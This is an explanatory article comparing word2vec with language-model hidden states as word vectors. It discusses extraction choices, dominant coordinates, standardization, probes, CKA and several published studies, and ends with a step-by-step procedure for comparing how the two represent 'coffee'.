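A language model's token embedding is the closest equivalent to a word2vec vector, because it is also a fixed row in a table. But it contains only what the model represents about a word before any layer runs. A word that the model splits into pieces has no token embedding of its own.

A word's hidden states include what the model's layers add to its input embedding, but computing them requires a text. That text can be just the word itself. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, compared using the word alone with averaging its hidden states over many sentences. Cosines between the averaged vectors matched people's ratings of word pairs much better. They suggest that a bare word is an unnatural input, which probably never appeared in the model's training data.

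If a word has several tokens, the researcher also has to combine their hidden states. For example, a Stanford course handout says BERT splits "kitten" into "kit" and "ten". Bommasani and colleagues tried averaging the hidden states, using only the last token's, and taking the largest or smallest value in each coordinate. Averaging worked best across the models they tested, including GPT-2. The last token's hidden state is still worth checking in a GPT-style model, because the hidden state at "kit" can't reflect the "ten" that follows.

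The table shows correlations with people's ratings on four sets of word pairs. The BERT vectors come from layer 6 of 24 and are averaged over about 250 sentences per word. The GPT-2 vectors are averaged over about 50 sentences per word and come from whichever layer did best on each test.

| Vectors | RG65 | WordSim353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.442 | 0.364 |
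| GloVe | 0.687 | 0.607 | 0.371 | 0.227 |
| BERT, 24 layers | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.512 | 0.406 |
| GPT-2, 24 layers | 0.533 | 0.683 | 0.451 | 0.306 |

BERT beat word2vec on all four tests. GPT-2 lost to word2vec on three, although on WordSim353 the difference was negligible.

The best layer depends on how many sentences are averaged to get each word's vector. On SimLex-999, the best layer of BERT moved from 1 to 6 and then 15 as the number of sentences per word rose from about 50 to 250 and then 500. Hidden states in later layers vary more with the context, so they need more averaging.

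*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) tested ten models, including BERT and five newer GPT-style ones, on 58 properties of words, such as concreteness and emotional tone. Averaging a word's vectors over 50 sentences gave the best results, followed by using the prompt "What is the meaning of the word [word]?" and then the bare word. In the GPT-style models, fewer than 1% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network. Many researchers use the last layer by default, which puts the language model at a disadvantage.

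Averaging makes the two models' vectors more comparable, but it discards the separation of meanings that distinguishes a language model from word2vec. The average for "bank" mixes the money and river meanings in proportion to how often each occurs in the sentences, much as word2vec's vector does.

A short prompt takes less compute than fifty sentences, but its wording affects the results. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, tested seven text-embedding models with eight ways of presenting a word. On SimLex-999, the correlation for Voyage AI's voyage-3 was −0.07 with the bare word and 0.59 with "Represent the semantic concept:" in front of it. For OpenAI's largest embedding model, a single space before the word lowered the correlation on WordSim353 from 0.72 to 0.55. The best prompt differed between models and tests, so choosing the prompt by its test score gives the language model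 an advantage over word2vec.

### A few coordinates that dominate the cosine

The dot product in the cosine formula has one term for each coordinate. If one coordinate is very large for every word, its term makes up nearly the whole sum. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each coordinate contributes to the average cosine between random tokens.

| Vectors | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the three largest |
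|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-2, layer 11 of 12 | 0.64 | 28% | 81% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 of 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |

Removing the three largest of the 768 coordinates from GPT-2's last layer gave new cosines that explained only 23% of the variation in the original ones, compared with 99% for word2vec. Yet setting those three GPT-2 coordinates to zero hardly changed the model's predictions. In the models tested, the dominant coordinates often responded to full stops or to the first position in the text. A cosine between two hidden states can therefore mostly measure something that has little to do with the words' meanings or the model's output.

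In the simplest case, all the vectors share a large component, and subtracting the average vector from each one (centring) removes it. Suppose "coffee" is (50, 2, 1), "tea" is (50, 1, 2), "treaty" is (50, −2, −1) and "senate" is (50, −1, −2). The cosine is 0.9996 between "coffee" and "tea" and 0.996 between "coffee" and "treaty", so all the words look alike. The average vector is (50, 0, 0). After centring, the cosine is 0.80 between "coffee" and "tea" and −1 between "coffee" and "treaty".

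Centring isn't enough if the large coordinate also varies a lot. Suppose its value is 60 for "coffee" and "treaty" and 40 for "tea" and "senate". Centring turns these values into 10 and −10, which are still much larger in magnitude than the other coordinates. Standardizing also divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates vary equally.

| Vectors | Cosine of "coffee" and "tea" | Cosine of "coffee" and "treaty" |
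|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Centred | −0.91 | 0.90 |
| Standardized | 0.20 | −0.33 |

Centring alone makes "coffee" seem similar to "treaty", and standardizing restores its similarity to "tea". Timkey and van Schijndel found the same problem in GPT-2's last layer, where standardizing improved the match with people's ratings but centring hardly helped. Standardizing improved the match in almost every layer of the four transformers they tested, and the later layers of the standardized models matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones.

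The last layer's poor reputation is therefore partly due to the use of cosine similarity. Dominant coordinates probably don't explain all of it, because Tikhomirova and Wulff used linear probes, which can give an unhelpful coordinate a small weight.

Standardizing can also change which pairs of phrases count as most similar. He et al. ranked pairs of noun compounds and their synonyms by their similarity in Llama 2, before and after standardizing. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.96 when the phrases appeared in natural English sentences, but only 0.65 when they appeared in neutral sentences.

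### Ratings, neighbours and probes

Human ratings show whether a model's distances match people's judgements, but the result depends on what people rated. SimLex-999 measures similarity, so "car" and "road" should score low, while MEN measures relatedness. In the published scores that Ranjan collected, word2vec has a correlation of 0.44 with SimLex-999 and 0.74 with MEN.

A more local comparison is to count how many of a word's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Suppose that the five words closest to "coffee" are "tea", "espresso", "cocoa", "cup" and "beans" in word2vec, and "tea", "espresso", "cocoa", "juice" and "latte" in a language model. The overlap is three out of five, or 60%. Two models can group words into the same broad categories, such as drinks and politics, and still have a low overlap.

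Analogies test for consistent offsets, but the scores also depend on nearest neighbours and on discarding the words of the question.

Probes can find properties that distances hide. But a probe can also succeed by learning the answers for individual words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check in which researchers train a second probe on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure as

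$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose that a probe recognizes names of drinks with 90% accuracy. If it also learns random labels with 85% accuracy, its selectivity is five percentage points, and we learn little about the vectors. If its accuracy on random labels is 55%, its selectivity is 35 points. In the 2019 experiments on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

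Selectivity can mislead too. Tikhomirova and Wulff predicted numerical ratings and measured the share of variance explained, which is negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. On the control, which used shuffled ratings, it ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. Selectivity subtracts the control score, so the worse a probe does on the control, the higher its selectivity. In the BERT-style models, the last fifth of the layers contained 7% of the best layers by selectivity but 30% by the uncorrected score. Reporting both selectivity and the uncorrected score avoids the problem.

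Intervening on a language model's vectors can show that the model uses what they represent, which none of these measures shows. For example, when researchers turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude, its answers changed. Word2vec has no later layers, so changing a word's vector only changes the calculation a person does with it.

### Representational similarity

Measures of representational similarity compare whole sets of words without matching one model's coordinates to the other's. In the simplest version, a researcher computes the cosine between the vectors for every pair of words in each model, then correlates the two lists of cosines. The two models' vectors can have different numbers of dimensions because the researcher compares only the cosines.

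Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses dot products instead. Let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of words $i$ and $j$ in one model after centring, and $L_{ij}$ the same in the other model. Then

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA is 1 if the two tables of dot products are the same except for an overall scale, and it can't be lower than 0. For example, take these invented, centred vectors:

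| Word | word2vec | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| coffee | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| tea | (1, −1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| treaty | (−2, 0) | (−2, −1, −1) |

They have the following dot products:

| Words | $K$, word2vec | $L$, language model |
|---|---|---|
| coffee and coffee | 2 | 2 |
| tea and tea | 2 | 2 |
| treaty and treaty | 4 | 6 |
| coffee and tea | 0 | 1 |
| coffee and treaty | −2 | −3 |
| tea and treaty | −2 | −3 |

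The last three rows count twice because each pair appears in both orders. The numerator is therefore $4+4+24+2\,(0+6+6)=56$. The squares add up to 40 for word2vec and 82 for the language model, so

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{56}{\sqrt{40\times82}}\approx0.98$$

If the language model's vectors for "tea" and "treaty" were swapped, "coffee" would be closest to "treaty", but CKA would still be 0.56. A researcher therefore needs to compare the score with one obtained after shuffling the words in one model. A high score also doesn't show why the models are similar. They may agree because of shared architecture or training text, including in Hu and colleagues' comparison of language models with word2vec.

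### Thirteen models on the same words

*Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) compares word2vec with newer models, using about 80,000 words from WordNet. It classes seven of the models as large language models: LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B, Mistral, OLMo, OpenELM, OpenAI's ADA-002 and a Google embedding model based on PaLM 2. The six older or smaller models are word2vec, GloVe and the sentence encoders SBERT, SimCSE, LASER and Universal Sentence Encoder.

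They gave each transformer a single word without context and used the final hidden state as the word's vector. The table shows accuracy on the Bigger Analogy Test Set using the standard method of adding an offset.

| Model | Grammatical endings | Word formation | Facts about the world | Dictionary relations | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA-002 | 76.1% | 67.7% | 11.5% | 9.7% | 41.2% |
| PaLM 2 embedding | 74.3% | 60.9% | 11.8% | 12.2% | 39.8% |
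| GloVe | 72.0% | 35.1% | 26.2% | 6.0% | 34.8% |
| word2vec | 77.5% | 31.9% | 13.7% | 6.2% | 32.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 23.0% | 27.1% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 14.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 7.9% | 9.9% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 5.0% |

The two commercial embedding models scored highest overall, mainly because they did better on word formation, such as "life" and "lifeless". Word2vec was slightly ahead of them on grammatical endings, and GloVe was well ahead on facts. With another method, which trains a classifier to recognize the right kind of answer, word2vec reached 93.2% on endings, the highest score of all. Over the whole test, word2vec scored 46.1% with this method, compared with 37.5% for ADA-002 and 53.4% for the PaLM 2 embedding model.

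The low scores of the open language models reflect how the vectors were extracted more than how good the models are. The vectors were taken from the last layer, using bare words as input, and other studies found that both choices work badly. LLaMA3-8B also did worse than LLaMA2-7B, although it is much better at answering questions, scoring 66.6% on the MMLU test compared with 46.2%. ADA-002 and the PaLM 2 model are products for turning text into vectors, so their success doesn't show that a GPT-style model's ordinary hidden states are good word vectors.

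Mahajan and colleagues also compared random pairs of words with related ones. Word2vec, GloVe, SBERT and PaLM 2 separated the two groups best. Centring reduced the high similarity between random words in the Llama and Mistral models but did not remove it, which is consistent with a few coordinates varying much more than the rest.

They then tested words in sentences, leaving out word2vec because it gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For each of 1,200 words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one set of sentences that used the word in different meanings and another set of sentences that paraphrased each other. In a good model, the word's vector should change a lot across the first set and only a little across the second.

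| Model | Average angle, different meanings | Average angle, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 55° | 25° |
| SBERT | 46° | 26° |
| OLMo | 64° | 43° |
| Mistral | 59° | 37° |
| LLaMA3-8B | 56° | 39° |

SimCSE, an older and smaller model than OLMo, had the largest gap between the angle for different meanings and the angle for paraphrases. Mahajan and colleagues credit OLMo with the best detection of different meanings because its angle for them was the largest, but its vectors also changed a lot between paraphrases. GPT-style models were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they can't use later words.

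### Word associations and hidden states

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a language model's word associations reveal how its hidden states arrange words. The study tested eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common nouns. In one task, the model chose the two words most related to a cue from a list of 16. In the other, it named five words associated with the cue, without a list to choose from.

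Two cues count as similar if the model gives similar answers to both. The researchers built count-based word vectors from these answers instead of from text, weighting the answers by positive PMI and comparing the vectors by cosine. They then correlated these similarities with those between the centred hidden states, and did the same for vectors from fastText and BERT. They also compared each model with the average of the other seven.

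| Source of similarities | Average correlation with hidden states |
|---|---|
| Other language models' hidden states | 0.74 |
| The model's own choices from a list | 0.43 |
| fastText | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

FastText, a close relative of word2vec, matched the hidden states slightly better than the model's own free associations did. It also did better than BERT, although the researchers took BERT's vectors from the last layer with a single short prompt. FastText and the language models shared 15% of each word's five nearest neighbours, whereas random lists drawn from 5,000 words would share about 0.1%.

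The extraction method also affected these results. The correlation between language models was about 0.8 when the words appeared in a fixed prompt and 0.57 when the researchers averaged over 50 natural sentences, so some of the agreement between models may come from using the same prompt. For choices from a list, the correlation peaked about 30% of the way through the network with prompts, but 72% of the way through with averages.

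Averaging also lowered the correlation with these choices from about 0.45 to 0.35, although it had given Tikhomirova and Wulff their best results. The tests measure different things. An average may better predict human ratings of a word, while a prompt that focuses on the word is closer to the situation in which the model makes its choices.

### Human judgements and brain scans

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported the largest advantage for a language model in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions instead of words. The prompt listed some example descriptions with their matching words, then ended with a new description, such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky". They used the hidden state from which the model would produce "moon" as its vector for the concept.

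They compared these vectors with fastText and with sense vectors, which represent each meaning of a word separately. LLaMA3-70B also did better than their other baselines, including word2vec.

| Test | LLaMA3-70B | fastText | Sense vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with SimLex-999 | 0.776 | 0.464 | 0.513 |
| Choosing the odd one out of three objects | 52.4% | 43.5% | 49.7% |
| Assigning objects to categories | 90.6% | 77.9% | 85.1% |

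In the odd-one-out test, guessing scores 33%, and disagreement among people limits any model to about 68%. LLaMA3-70B did worst when people chose by colour or texture. Its vectors also predicted ratings of properties such as the speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and property.

However, the two models received different information. LLaMA3-70B read a description that made the meaning clear, while fastText had only a word such as "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Sense vectors remove much of this disadvantage. They closed about 70% of the gap in the odd-one-out test and 57% in the category test, but only 16% on SimLex-999, so ambiguity doesn't explain most of the SimLex-999 gap.

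Xu and colleagues also used brain scans of three people looking at pictures of objects. For each small region of the brain, they fitted a linear formula that predicted its activity from the vector for the pictured object's concept. They calculated how much of the variation in activity only LLaMA3-70B explained, how much only fastText explained, and how much both explained. LLaMA3-70B explained considerably more across the visual system, and fastText explained little that LLaMA3-70B did not. In the areas that process basic visual information, vectors derived from people's similarity judgements explained more than LLaMA3-70B did.

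This is evidence that the language model's vectors contain more of the information that is active in the brain when people see an object. It isn't evidence that the brain computes like a language model. Again, only one of the models was given a description.

### Unequal training text, vectors and tests

LLaMA3-70B was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. The largest phrase model that Mikolov and colleagues described was trained on 33 billion words, several hundred times less. None of the comparisons in this section used models of both kinds trained on the same text, so they can't show how much of a language model's advantage comes from using context and how much from training on more text.

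Jenkins and colleagues came closer by training both kinds of model on historical texts, but they had too little text to settle the question for large models. A better test would be to train word2vec on the same documents as a model such as OLMo, whose developers have published its training text.

Longer vectors make it easier for a linear probe to fit its training labels. With 4,096 coordinates, a probe can usually fit any labels for 4,000 training words, which it can't do with 300, so only its accuracy on new words is informative. Longer vectors don't guarantee a better result, though. The PaLM 2 embedding model easily beat LLaMA3-8B on analogies, with 768 coordinates to LLaMA3-8B's 4,096.

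A difference in vocabulary can favour word2vec. Word2vec covered only about 50,000 of Mahajan and colleagues' 80,000 words, and the right answer to an analogy is easier to find among fewer wrong candidates. Word2vec also has no vector for a word outside its vocabulary, and leaving such words out of the comparison hides this weakness.

Most of the tests date from the period of static vectors and present words outside any sentence, so they favor word2vec. They measure how well a language model can imitate a table of word vectors. Tests such as Word-in-Context favor language models, because a fixed vector can't do better than chance on them.

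### A procedure for one concept

Suppose the question is whether a language model, compared with word2vec, represents "coffee" more as a drink, like "tea", or more as part of a scene, like "cup" and "café".

1. Write down the prediction before looking at any vectors. For example, "tea" might rank above "cup" among the neighbours of "coffee" in the language model but not in word2vec. Choose a few hundred comparison words that both models cover, including drinks, kitchen objects and unrelated words.
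2. Train word2vec on the language model's training text or a large sample of it. If that text isn't public, train word2vec on several amounts of similar text and check whether the result changes as the amount grows. Try a narrow and a wide window, since the width affects whether word2vec favours similar or related words.
3. Extract the language model's vectors in at least three ways: the token embedding, the hidden state in a fixed prompt with the word near the end, and an average over 50 or more natural sentences. Average the pieces of split words, and check whether using only the last piece changes the result.
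4. Choose the layer and the prompt with a separate set of words, then report the results for the other layers too.
5. Standardize the coordinates of both models, using many words besides the ones in the test. Report the uncorrected cosines as well.
6. Compare the neighbours of "coffee" within the same list of candidates. For the whole set of words, calculate the correlation of cosines or CKA, and repeat the calculation with shuffled words.
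7. If the question concerns a property, such as being a drink, train a linear probe on each model. Reduce both sets of vectors to the same number of principal components, use a control task, and test the probes on words that they haven't seen.
8. Put "coffee" in sentences about drinking, farming and colours, with the informative words before it. Word2vec needs a baseline that can also use these words, such as the average of its vectors for the sentence. Otherwise, the test only confirms that a fixed vector doesn't change.
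9. Replace the part of the hidden state that seems to represent "coffee" with the corresponding part for "tea", and check whether the model's next words change as expected. Do the same with a random direction of equal size as a control.
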